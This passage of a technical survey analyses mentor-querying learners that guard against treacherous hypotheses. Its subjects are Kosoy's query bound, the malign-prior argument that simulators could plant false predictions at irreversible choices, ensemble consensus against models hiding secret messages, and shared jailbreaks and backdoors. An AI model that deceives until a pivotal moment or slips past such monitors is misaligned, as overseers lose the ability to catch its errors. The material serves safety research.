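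Cohen answered that the learner asks a question whenever plausible hypotheses disagree, rather than choosing in advance which moments deserve one, so treachery itself triggers a question. In Cohen's view, a treacherous hypothesis's only chance is that other hypotheses trigger so many questions that the operators lose patience and make the learner less cautious. Christiano's argument works if the mentor can answer only a fixed number of questions. Cohen's standard was whether the long-run share of steps with a question is tolerable, and by that standard it can count as a success for the learner if a treachery comes much later and still triggers a question.

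Other commenters worried that treacherous hypotheses might exactly match the true hypothesis's predictions until the true hypothesis had dropped out of the set that the learner consults, and then all err together. Cohen replied that setting the imitator's threshold cautiously enough prevents this, as the theorem about the top set implies. The remaining problem is how long the learner keeps asking the mentor questions.

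### A rule that allows for a known amount of treachery

Kosoy sketched a rule that turns the ratio into an explicit limit. The rule requires the designer to know in advance an upper limit ε on the total prior weight of all treacherous hypotheses, which Kosoy calls malign, and a lower limit δ on the prior weight of the true one. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier sections.) There are two possible answers, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty.

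The learner first discards all hypotheses with a weight below δ. In every round it adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, which gives p₀, and of those that predict 1, which gives p₁. Then it follows these instructions:

- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1, answer 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 0, answer 1.
- Otherwise ask the mentor, and eliminate every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer.

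A lead of more than ε is enough because treacherous hypotheses can't have produced it alone. Suppose 0 has such a lead and all the treacherous weight supports it. Without that weight, 0 would still have at least p₀ − ε, which is more than p₁. The learner therefore gives the same answer as a weighted vote among the other hypotheses.

To count the questions, let W be the total weight of the surviving hypotheses. The learner asks only if the two sides are within ε of each other, so the smaller side has a weight of at least (W − ε)/2. Whichever answer is right, the mentor's reply eliminates at least this much. The amount by which W exceeds ε therefore at least halves with every question, and after about log₂(1/ε) questions W is at most 2ε. From then on, each question still eliminates at least one hypothesis. Every hypothesis weighs at least δ, so no more than 2ε/δ of them can be left. The total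 is at most about

log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ.

Kosoy states the result as order log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, of which ten may be treacherous, the limit is about 27 questions, whereas a learner that must never be wrong can need 1,023.

The table assumes a true hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 0.8 seconds per answer.

| Treacherous weight divided by true weight (ε/δ) | Questions while the weight halves, about | Questions after that, at most | Mentor's time, at most |
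|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997 | 20 | 14 minutes |
| 2²⁰ | 980 | 2.1 million | 19 days |
| 2³⁰ | 970 | 2.1 billion | 54 years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 900 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10²² years |

With a ratio of 10, a mentor could answer all the questions in a few minutes, even though enumeration over the same class could require 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In the last row, treacherous hypotheses make up only 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ of the prior, but the limit is useless because the truth has even less prior weight. The formula also fits Christiano's example with N decisions. All N − 1 wrong hypotheses are treacherous there, so the ratio is N − 1 and the limit is again proportional to N.

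Christiano agreed that the rule settles the number of questions for Bayesian predictors when the human's behavior is deterministic. For a human who acts partly at random, Christiano expected the number to be of order (ε/δ)², because treachery could then consist of small, hard-to-detect shifts in probabilities. A ratio of 10 would then mean about 100 questions, and a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ would mean about 2²⁰⁰. Nobody in the thread proved this estimate. One reply warned that infinitely many probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, which can't happen if each of them is exactly 0 or 1.

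### Assumptions behind the rule

The designer has to know ε and δ, and Kosoy concedes that determining them is not easy. Treacherous hypotheses can change the result of the vote if the chosen ε is too small, and the learner may discard the true hypothesis before learning begins if δ is too large.

The rule also assumes that a predictor is safe if it uses only hypotheses that are not treacherous. Kosoy finds this plausible but would like a formal justification. The assumption clearly fails for the doctor with 1,024 possible danger levels. Suppose the true level is 300 and the designer allows for ten treacherous rules. A patient with a value of 400 is safe under 624 rules and in danger under 400, so the learner follows the majority and sends the patient home without asking. The patient may die even though no hypothesis was treacherous. If the learner sees the right answer only when it asks,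 it can repeat the error with every similar patient. The rule protects only against treachery, so it suits decisions in which other mistakes do little harm.

In an earlier comment, Kosoy called a similar assumption cheating. A series of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. Kosoy would rather assume that any dangerous strategy takes many extra bits to describe, even given a full description of the mentor.

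Kosoy says people should question the third safety assumption, that asking never makes a safe course of action unsafe. Christiano raised the possibility that all well-behaved AI systems would stop and wait for humans at the same moment. Christiano also expected the rule to require a lot of computation. An efficient learning algorithm probably works with one hypothesis most of the time, but this learner has to keep evaluating rival hypotheses, which could multiply the computation for each prediction by ε/δ. Kosoy hoped that efficient algorithms could consider several plausible hypotheses at once without evaluating all of them.

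### Whether treachery takes fewer bits than honesty

Under a simplicity prior, the weight of a treacherous hypothesis relative to the true one doubles with each bit by which it is shorter. Christiano considered models of a trillion bits and would not be surprised if an honest model took 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. That difference is one part in ten billion of the model's length, but it would give the treacherous model 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the honest one. He gave significant probability to a ratio at least this large.

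Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is the shorter one. A treacherous hypothesis must compute the truth to avoid being ruled out, and must also compute when to deviate from it. The part that computes the truth should therefore be a shorter program by itself.

Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to write down than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. If the honest model is a detailed simulation of a human, a short program that reasons its way to this simulation contains the honest model but has a shorter description. If the program that does this reasoning also has goals of its own, treachery takes few extra bits. Cohen's argument would work if designers could use the same reasoning without the goals. Christiano remarked that designers could then use the shortest model and would need no other protection, so the argument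 assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved.

They also discussed how 100 saved bits would translate into questions. A single question at the right moment would eliminate one treacherous hypothesis, even if it had 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the truth. But Christiano noted that adding up to 100 arbitrary bits to it would give around 2¹⁰⁰ different treacherous programs, all no longer than the honest one. If the added bits do nothing, these programs all turn treacherous at the same moment, so one question eliminates them all. But 100 bits that encode a date can specify more moments than will occur while any system is running, so the learner might face a dissenting hypothesis at every decision.

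### Simulated worlds and bridge rules

The main argument for a large ratio concerns hypotheses about simulations. A hypothesis that explains what an AI system observes has to describe the laws of a universe and also include what researchers call a bridge rule, which identifies the system's data within that universe. In a universe like ours, this rule takes many bits because it has to connect basic physics with, for example, the pixels of one particular camera.

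In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) summarizes Christiano's argument that a hypothesis can avoid some of this penalty under the Solomonoff prior, a simplicity prior over all programs. Another universe might have simpler laws and contain intelligent beings who simulate ours. If the shortest program that predicts a human works by running that universe and reading off the simulation, the beings there control part of the prediction and have a motive to alter it.

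Kosoy explains the savings in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The simulators could write their output somewhere that is easy to specify in terms of basic physics, such as the spins of certain electrons. This might save a hundred bits, which would make the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the ordinary world from the system's point of view. The simulators would make correct predictions until the system faced an irreversible choice, such as whether to replace itself with different software. They would then make a false prediction, which would refute the simulation hypothesis only after the system had made the choice.

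In the 2021 thread, Kosoy first replied that a high ratio would mean we are in such a simulation, and would therefore have bigger problems than AI risk. Kosoy withdrew this argument after seeing that the advantage comes from the bridge rule. From the system's position, it is improbable that its data would come from this particular machine, and the simulation hypothesis explains why they do, since simulators would target exactly such a machine. People who observe the same world from elsewhere don't have this reason to believe the hypothesis.

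### A prior with a budget for bridge rules

Kosoy then proposed a prior intended to remove this advantage. Each hypothesis has two parts. The first is a program, drawn from the usual simplicity prior, that represents the laws of physics. These laws should be short to write down but may require enormous computation. The second is a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the program's output symbol by symbol and has a limited number of internal states. It represents the bridge rule, which should be easy to compute but may be long to write down. The prior draws the number of states from a distribution that often gives large values, then chooses the automaton's instructions at random.

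Every hypothesis therefore already includes a large automaton, so Kosoy argued that simulators would gain nothing from a short bridge rule. The hope was to prove that two agents in the same universe reach similar beliefs if they have this prior and roughly the same information.

Christiano had considered a similar idea and found a problem with giant universes. A very short program can run all possible programs side by side. If complexity in the bridge rule carries no penalty, the automaton can pick out whichever computation an attacker wants.

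Kosoy answered that the automaton's complexity lowers a hypothesis's prior probability, because the automaton's instructions are random. To pick out a program of n bits, the automaton needs about n states with particular instructions. In an automaton with m states, where m is much larger than n, the probability of this is about m⁻ⁿ, compared with 2⁻ⁿ for writing the program down directly. With n = 100 and m = 1,000, these probabilities are 10⁻³⁰⁰ and about 10⁻³⁰. Moving the choice of program into the bridge rule therefore makes a hypothesis far less likely.

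This answers the objection about giant universes, but the same arithmetic seems to count against honest hypotheses. If the rule that connects physics with a camera needs many particular states, it is also very unlikely to arise at random, so a simulator's simpler rule is favored again. Without the theorem Kosoy hoped for, it is unclear how much of the simulator's advantage the proposal removes.

Christiano worried more broadly that a designer has to get everything right, since an attacker can exploit any remaining gap between the prior and sensible beliefs. Such a gap could come from the choice of programming language or from a mistake in how the system reasons about its own place in the world. Kosoy thought most gaps would do little harm. If a prior wrongly favors some kind of universe, the simulators it favors will mostly have evolved in universes of that kind and will tend to share the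 bias. They will then aim at targets that fit the bias, which makes them weaker rivals to the truth about our world. In the formula, most biases would change ε and δ in similar proportions. Christiano doubted this would hold unless the prior that designers write down very closely matches the one they really believe.

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to do without bridge rules. Their hypotheses cover both physical states and the results of computations, and a mathematical operation determines which computations a given universe runs. An agent can then locate itself through these computations, so a hypothesis doesn't need bits to specify which observer the agent is. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy conjectures that different agents in the same universe would then come to agree, which would block this kind of attack. If true, the conjecture would still not directly supply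 a value for ε/δ, because it concerns agreement between agents.

### Later arguments about the ratio

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the problem doesn't depend on description length. Suppose an AI system predicts whether people will later approve of going to war. If other civilizations simulate millions of such moments using few resources, the system may conclude that it is probably in a simulation and predict whatever the simulators would show it. Changing only how the prior measures simplicity would not solve this problem.

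Matolcsi's remedy is to weigh each possibility by how much depends on the decision. A choice in the real world may affect large parts of the universe, while the same choice in a short simulation affects almost nothing, so the simulations count for little even if there are many of them. For a learner that asks a mentor, this would replace the prior weights in the vote with weights that reflect the stakes. Kosoy's count of questions would still apply to any fixed set of weights, but the designer would have to show that the new weights make ε/δ small. Matolcsi doubts that any of this matters in the near future.

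In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes being skeptical of the argument at first but coming to accept part of it. A simplicity prior does not assume that a computer inside the universe is doing the predicting, so that fact is surprising under the prior and needs an explanation. But Wyeth lists many conditions that the simulators' universe would have to meet. It needs simple laws and must produce intelligent life fairly quickly, since pointing to a very late time takes extra bits. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes and have a great deal of computing power, and they may have to coordinate with simulators elsewhere.

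Wyeth says in a reply to a comment that running more simulations doesn't multiply the simulators' prior weight by the number of copies. One reason is that specifying one copy among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the trillionfold gain in number.

Wyeth also argues that the simulation hypotheses lose weight over time. The simulators intervene at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. There are few short descriptions, so these moments eventually become rare. Each one that passes without intervention counts against the hypotheses. But this can take many years, and the risk is greatest at the pivotal moments. Commenters added that a limit on total prediction error gives no protection, because a hypothesis can stay well within the limit while making a single error at a time the simulators choose. One commenter offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of why such limits would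 rule out treacherous hypotheses.

Wyeth guesses that the simplicity prior probably isn't malign in practice. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a forum index that its editor updated in February 2026, lists no newer post on the subject. Wyeth thinks that the honest hypothesis can't need many more bits than its simulated rival, but a mentor would need to know how many more. Under Kosoy's rule, a difference of 20 bits allows 19 days of questions and one of 30 bits allows 54 years. None of these arguments gives an estimate that precise.

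## A hypothesis class the size of a large neural network

Unlike the limit under Kosoy's rule, most limits depend on the full length of the true hypothesis, and the worked examples so far have mostly used lengths of 1,000 bits or less. Large language models learn to predict text about physics, medicine, law and everyday human decisions, so the number of bits in such a model is a rough guide to how long a realistic hypothesis about the physical and social world would be.

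### From two terabytes to a billion bits

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has one trillion of them, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. In October 2026, the company released them for anyone to download, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. If each parameter takes 16 bits, a common format, the model takes 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes, which is about a sixth of the length Christiano guessed.

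This figure is generous, because a trained network usually works almost as well when its parameters are stored much less precisely. Lower figures come from research on why language models can predict text they haven't seen. The basic theorem in this field concerns a model with a description of L bits that has trained on m independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average error on new examples exceeds its average error on the training examples by at most

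Δ · √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

where Δ is the range of possible errors. The theorem rests on a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ for each model, just like the simplicity prior. A shorter description gives a better guarantee, so researchers in this field look for the shortest description of a trained network that they can find.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first guarantees for language models that were better than random guessing, including some for models with over 800 million parameters. It counted each document as one example, which made m so small that only drastically compressed models had such guarantees, and these models wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead counted each token, a word or part of a word, as an example. This required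 a different proof because tokens in a document depend on one another, but it raised m to 1.2 trillion, which allowed much longer descriptions. For LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, rounding each parameter to between 2 and 4 bits was enough compression, so L is between 1.4 × 10¹¹ and 2.8 × 10¹¹.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the theorem and applied it to models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In a typical case, with 3 bits and 20 training tokens per parameter, the loss on new text is at most about 1.8 nats per token higher than the training loss, which is around 2 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats. At 3 bits per parameter, a model with 12 billion parameters takes 3.6 × 10¹⁰ bits.

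Rounding can't go below one bit per parameter, however little the network has learned. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this limit by describing the training process instead of the finished parameters. Their method works like a conversation between a sender and a receiver:

1. Both start with the same untrained network, the student, and the same random-number generator. Each can therefore produce an identical numbered list of texts that the student might write.
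2. The sender also has a teacher, a network that learns from real text and stays somewhat ahead of the student.
3. The sender selects a text from the list, using a rule under which the selected texts follow the teacher's probabilities, and transmits only its number.
4. Both train their copy of the student on this text and repeat the process.

Each message's length in bits is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, a standard measure of how far one set of predictions is from another. If the two networks agree, the first text on the list works and the message is only a few bits long. The total number of bits therefore reflects what the student still had to learn, and the randomness of the text adds almost nothing.

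For networks trained on 20 tokens per parameter, Qiu and colleagues calculate a description length of about one bit per parameter, or about 10⁹ bits for their largest network, which has a billion parameters. The length of the message can be calculated without finding the right text on each list, which could take impossibly long. They found that among networks that predict equally well, larger ones have shorter descriptions, so the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of description length.

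Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They call this quantity epiplexity. A quick way to estimate it is to plot the network's loss during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. Random data contribute nothing, because the loss never falls. For text, the loss falls in a regular way as training data increase, and in the limit of unlimited computing power this leads to the formula

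S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β),

where D is the number of tokens and S is in nats. For language, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 billion. A trillion tokens then contain about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits of structure, and the unpredictable part of the text takes about 30 times as many bits. There is no ceiling: ten times as much text contains about five times as much structure.

The area under the curve is a heuristic estimate, typically several times larger than the length from requential coding, but it does seem to measure something useful. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) applied it to synthetic training data from 26 computer programs. Networks trained first on data with more structure tended to predict ordinary text better later, while the amount of unpredictable content made no difference.

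A much shorter description of the world may exist, since the laws of physics might fit into a small program. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes according to a simple fixed rule. They trained networks to predict its state 64 steps ahead. Networks with little computing power had to learn more and more of the patterns that the rule produces. Above a certain threshold, networks that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the description length suddenly dropped. But a real learner could not predict a hospital's patients by simulating their atoms, so it has to use the longer description.

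The calculations below use 10⁹ bits as the low figure and 1.6 × 10¹³ bits as the high one. The low figure is for a network that is small by current standards and encodes much less information about the world than Mistral's. Neither network models the world exactly, so a class of networks of this size would not satisfy realizability either.

### Four growth laws

Suppose 100 people each spend 2,000 hours a year answering a learner's questions. At 0.8 seconds per question, they can answer 900 million a year. Most decisions about patients or power plants take longer. At one minute per question, the same people can answer 12 million a year.

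The table shows how four of the limits from earlier sections grow with 1/w, which is about 2ⁿ for a true hypothesis of n bits. It omits constant factors because they make no visible difference at this scale.

| Growth of the limit | What it limits | With 10⁹ bits | With 1.6 × 10¹³ bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of 1/w | Mistakes under majority vote, or questions under Kosoy's rule if treachery has little weight | 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
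| 100th root of 1/w | Abstentions if the learner may make 99 mistakes | 10^(3 million) | 10^(48 billion) |
| 1/w | Questions from a learner that must never be wrong | 10^(300 million) | 10^(4.8 trillion) |
| Fourth power of 1/w | Steps before the imitator's bound stops being vacuous | 10^(1.2 billion) | 10^(19 trillion) |

Every limit except the logarithmic one is vacuous. A machine that had made a billion decisions per second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ by now, which is less than 2⁸⁹. A limit proportional to 1/w is therefore vacuous even at a length of 89 bits. It would still be vacuous if the low figure of 10⁹ bits were ten million times too high, so it hardly matters which of the measured lengths is best.

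Allowing more mistakes doesn't make the root law's limit on abstentions practical either, unless the number of mistakes allowed is enormous. With a million permitted mistakes and 10⁹ bits, the limit is still about 10³⁰⁷. With 100 million permitted mistakes, it falls to about 100 billion, and the staff would take 114 years to answer that many questions at 0.8 seconds per question.

The logarithmic law makes learning slow but not impossible. At 0.8 seconds per answer, the staff of 100 would need a little over a year for 10⁹ questions and about 18,000 years for 1.6 × 10¹³. At one minute per answer, even 10⁹ questions would take them 83 years. But the mentor doesn't have to supply all the bits the learner needs. By the formula for epiplexity, a network can extract about 0.09 bits of structure from each token of existing text, so ordinary training can provide most of them. However, the logarithmic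 law applies only if the learner is allowed to make mistakes, or if the designer can show that treacherous hypotheses have little weight compared with the true one.

The theorem about language models gives useful guarantees with 10¹¹ bits, while a KWIK bound fails at 89. The theorem needs a number of examples roughly proportional to L, but the KWIK learner may need a question for every hypothesis, of which there can be 2ᴸ. The theorem needs fewer because it limits only the average error, which hardly changes if a model is badly wrong about one token in a million. Lotfi and colleagues' version also covers only new continuations of passages in the training data, not new passages, and a mentor is most useful in situations the learner has never met.

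### A few networks in place of the whole class

No computer could store 2^(10⁹) hypotheses, let alone check whether they agree. In practice, developers use an ensemble, a handful of trained networks that stand in for the whole class. The system acts when the networks agree and abstains or asks for help when they don't.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply this idea to models that generate text or images. Their concern is harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. They assume that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. For each request, their algorithm does the following:

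1. It picks one of the k models at random and has it generate a candidate output.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models gives to this candidate.
3. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the candidate, it tries again. After R rejections, it abstains.

If s is smaller than k and only one model would produce the candidate, the s lowest probabilities are near zero and the algorithm almost certainly rejects it. Cohen and colleagues' imitator also relies on the lowest probabilities. Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. A larger R means fewer abstentions but a weaker guarantee.

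They tested the algorithm with 30 requests for images, such as a horse running through a meadow. Two of the three sources were ordinary runs of the image model Janus-Pro-7B. The third used the same model to hide a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would have returned a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. The consensus algorithm never returned one, and its abstentions fell as R rose:

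| Tries before abstaining (R) | Share of requests with an abstention |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 0% |

These low rates largely follow from the design. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they gave every ordinary picture the same probability p, while the third source gave it zero. The average of the two lowest values is then p/2 and the average of all three is 2p/3, so the algorithm accepts an ordinary picture with probability 3/4. Two thirds of the candidates are ordinary, so half of all tries succeed. The expected abstention rate is therefore 50% for R = 1 and halves with each further try, which is consistent with the results for 30 requests. If all three sources were the same model, the algorithm would never abstain.

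Separately developed models agree less. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap of two models by taking the lower of their two probabilities for each possible output and adding these up. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, the abstention rate is at most 0.9ᴿ. Getting this limit below 10% requires R = 22, and the guarantee then allows 22 times the risk of the safe models. For long texts the overlap can be exponentially small, so the algorithm would abstain almost every time. The algorithm is better suited to yes-or-no decisions, where overlap is the same as agreement.

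*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up, already presents an algorithm designed to abstain less. After R rejections, the algorithm tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected candidates.

*MOSAIC* (2026) describes a system that chooses three language models whose strengths suit each exam question. If all three give the same answer, the system can accept it without calling another model to combine their responses. The three agreed on 960 of 2,100 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, or 46%. If a human mentor replaced that other model and answered whenever the three did not all agree, the mentor would have to answer the remaining 1,140 questions, or 54%.

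The mentor would also miss many errors. The unanimous answers were right only 83% of the time, so about 164 wrong answers would have gone unchecked. Calling the further model on the questions with unanimous answers didn't help, as it was right 82% of the time.

The three models tended to make errors on the same questions. All three were right on 38% of the questions. If their errors had been independent and their accuracies equal, each model would have been right about 72% of the time, and all three would have been wrong together on 28% × 28% × 28% of the questions, or about 2%. That would give 44 unanimous errors out of 2,100 questions, even if models that were wrong always chose the same wrong answer, and fewer if their accuracies were unequal. The actual number was almost four times as large.

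The way the models disagree also helps show whether an ensemble's answer can be trusted. *DiscoUQ* (2026) estimates this from features such as how certain the majority sounds. On benchmarks it had not trained on, it scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, it would rate the wrong one as more trustworthy about a fifth of the time.

### Errors that all the networks share

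*Augur* (2026) restates a classic result about voting. If three judges are each right with probability p and err independently, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.9, this is 97.2%. As their errors become correlated, the majority's advantage over a single judge disappears.

Correlated errors do even more harm when disagreement between judges is what triggers a question. Three judges who are each 90% accurate and err independently are all wrong in only one case in 1,000. If their errors coincide completely, they are all wrong in one case in ten, and they never ask because they never disagree. An experimenter who measured only the number of questions would record zero, the best possible score.

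The same applies to numerical predictions. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses an ensemble to detect unfamiliar environments. It splits the average squared error of the ensemble's members into the variance of their predictions around their average and the squared distance between that average and the truth. Suppose three networks estimate the risk of an action at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the true risk is 30%. The variance is about 0.7 and the squared distance is 784. The system can calculate the variance, which is low and so suggests that the estimate is accurate, but it can't calculate the distance without knowing the true risk.

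Networks trained in the same way are likely to make similar errors. Qiu and colleagues also measured the description length of ensembles of up to eight networks that started from different random values but trained on the same stream of text. A single series of messages was enough to reconstruct the whole ensemble, and adding networks shortened the description needed to reach a given loss. The eight networks are therefore close to one hypothesis with eight random starting points, and if the training text contains a falsehood, all eight can learn it.

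Kalai and colleagues mention another shared weakness. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, and some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers. If all the models give the same harmful response, the consensus algorithm can return it. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, is easier to defend against, as long as the attacker can't plant the same one in more than k − s of the models.

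The theorems don't have this gap because they guarantee, at least with high probability, that the true hypothesis is among those the learner consults. There is no such guarantee for three trained networks, which may all match the mentor's behavior on the training data and all depart from it in the same unfamiliar situation.

An ensemble sends the mentor few questions because it leaves out most hypotheses, including those that match the truth except in one rare case, which are responsible for the large query bounds. Nothing in training favors such an exception, so an ensemble will hardly ever include a network that has one, and the mentor doesn't have to rule the exceptions out one at a time. When one of these exceptions is real, though, the networks all miss it and the mentor isn't asked. Developers can make shared errors less likely by using networks with different designs and training data,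 but such networks also disagree more often about harmless cases, so the mentor has more questions to answer.

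## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A learner can compare the current case with cases the mentor has already judged, and ask if none is similar, instead of checking whether its hypotheses agree. Plaut and colleagues analyze such a learner and find that the number of questions it asks grows only mildly with the richness of the hypothesis class, but steeply with the number of features that describe a case.

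### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

In each of T steps, the learner sees an input and either acts or queries the mentor, who then chooses the action. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step if none has happened before. The learner tries to maximize the product of all T payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in the whole run.

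Most theorems about this kind of learning instead add up the payoffs and require only that the average loss per step approach zero, which is too lenient here. A learner with a constant 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

The learner's regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the learner's own. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as T grows. The guarantee offers little safety if the mentor is reckless, so they recommend using such a system only with a mentor who is almost always safe. The learner learns only from the mentor's actions. It never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was.

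### Similar cases with similar risks

The mentor's answer about one case is useful for other cases only if the cases have something in common. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalization: an action that the mentor would take in a similar situation is nearly as good in this one. They describe each situation as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each feature. (In this section n no longer stands for a number of bits.) For any two situations x and x′, they require that

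|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a in that situation, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations, and L is a constant.

Suppose sending a patient home is safe below the danger level, and above it the risk rises by 0.1 percentage points per unit of the blood value, so L is 0.001. If the specialist has sent home a patient with a value of 299, a doctor who does the same with a patient at 304 adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the risk. If the risk jumped from zero to 50% at the danger level, the doctor could not draw this conclusion.

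In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did rise abruptly above 3 mm, they argue, a better encoding of the images would place the two spots far apart. The learner needs to know only how far the current case is from the nearest relevant known one, not the encoding or L. But whoever designs the distance measure then has to make it reflect jumps in risk that nobody may have discovered yet.

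### Why similarity is not enough

Even with local generalization, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Plaut and colleagues prove this for random inputs between 0 and 1 and a learner that knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is safe at the edges, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle, the highest value that local generalization allows. Since both actions are safe at every edge, knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the learner find it in the next, so it has to guess in any section where it has never asked.

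With more sections, the learner guesses more often, but each guess carries less risk. If f equaled T, the learner would survive with a probability of at least about e^(−L/2) (61% for L = 1), even if it always guessed wrong. The proof therefore uses an f well above the number of queries but well below T.

Suppose L is 1, the run has a billion steps, the learner asks 100,000 questions and there are 10 million sections. The learner asks no questions in at least 99% of the sections, and there it guesses wrong about half the time, with an average risk of 1 in 40 million per wrong guess. The risks add up to about 12.4, so the chance of surviving the run is about e^(−12.4), or 4 in a million.

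The safe actions can form any of 2ᶠ patterns, and the learner can't rule any of them out, just as the bar owner can't rule out any pattern of fights. The class of possible mentors therefore has VC dimension f, which grows without limit as the runs get longer. The theorem doesn't apply to classes with a finite VC dimension, and Plaut and colleagues have an algorithm that works for many of these.

### Voting on the action and checking the distance

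The algorithm first replaces the class, which may be infinite, with a finite list of policies that approximate it closely. All policies on the list start with equal weight. In each step, the learner does the following:

1. With a fixed probability p, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. If it has not queried, it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and considers the action that this policy recommends.
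3. It searches its recorded cases for the nearest one in which the mentor took this same action. If that case is farther away than a set threshold, the learner queries the mentor and records the new case.
4. Otherwise it takes the action.

The weighted vote limits how often the chosen policy disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits the harm from each disagreement. The mentor took any action that passes the check in a similar case, so the action adds at most L times the threshold to the risk. The total added risk is at most this amount multiplied by the number of disagreements, so the learner can make some mistakes as long as each adds little risk.

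The vote keeps disagreements rare if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are smoothed, which means that the adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input instead of the input itself. This distribution may not give any set of inputs more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. With σ = 1, the inputs are uniformly random, and with σ = 0.01, the adversary can concentrate them on 1% of the space.

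Smoothing weakens the adversary that keeps splitting a continuous range of danger levels at its midpoint. Once the remaining interval is a millionth of the original range, a smoothed adversary with σ = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a danger level inside it.

### From the size of the class to the number of features

The expected number of queries is at most of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) log T + diamⁿ).

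Here d is the VC or Littlestone dimension of the class, n is the number of dimensions of the input, and diam is the largest distance between any two inputs. The added risk of catastrophe is at most of order

T^(−1/(2n+1)) · (dL/σ) log T.

The table shows the powers of T for a run of a billion steps and leaves out all other factors.

| Dimensions of the input (n) | Share of steps with a query | Added risk of catastrophe |
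|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 99% |

At 0.8 seconds per answer, a mentor would need about 290 days to answer the questions for one dimension and 15 years for ten. A 32-by-32-pixel grayscale image has 1,024 dimensions if each pixel is a feature, although a learned summary of it might have far fewer.

These shares are also lower limits, because the algorithm sets p, the probability of a random query, to exactly T^(−1/(4n+2)). It therefore asks in at least 3%, 61% or 99.5% of steps, even if the class contains only two policies, for which enumeration would need a single question. A designer could choose a smaller p, but the learner might then disagree with the mentor more often, and the limit on the added risk would be weaker.

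The number of dimensions matters so much because the recorded cases have to cover the space of inputs. If every input must be within about 0.1 of a recorded case, ten cases are enough for a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes on the order of 10 billion.

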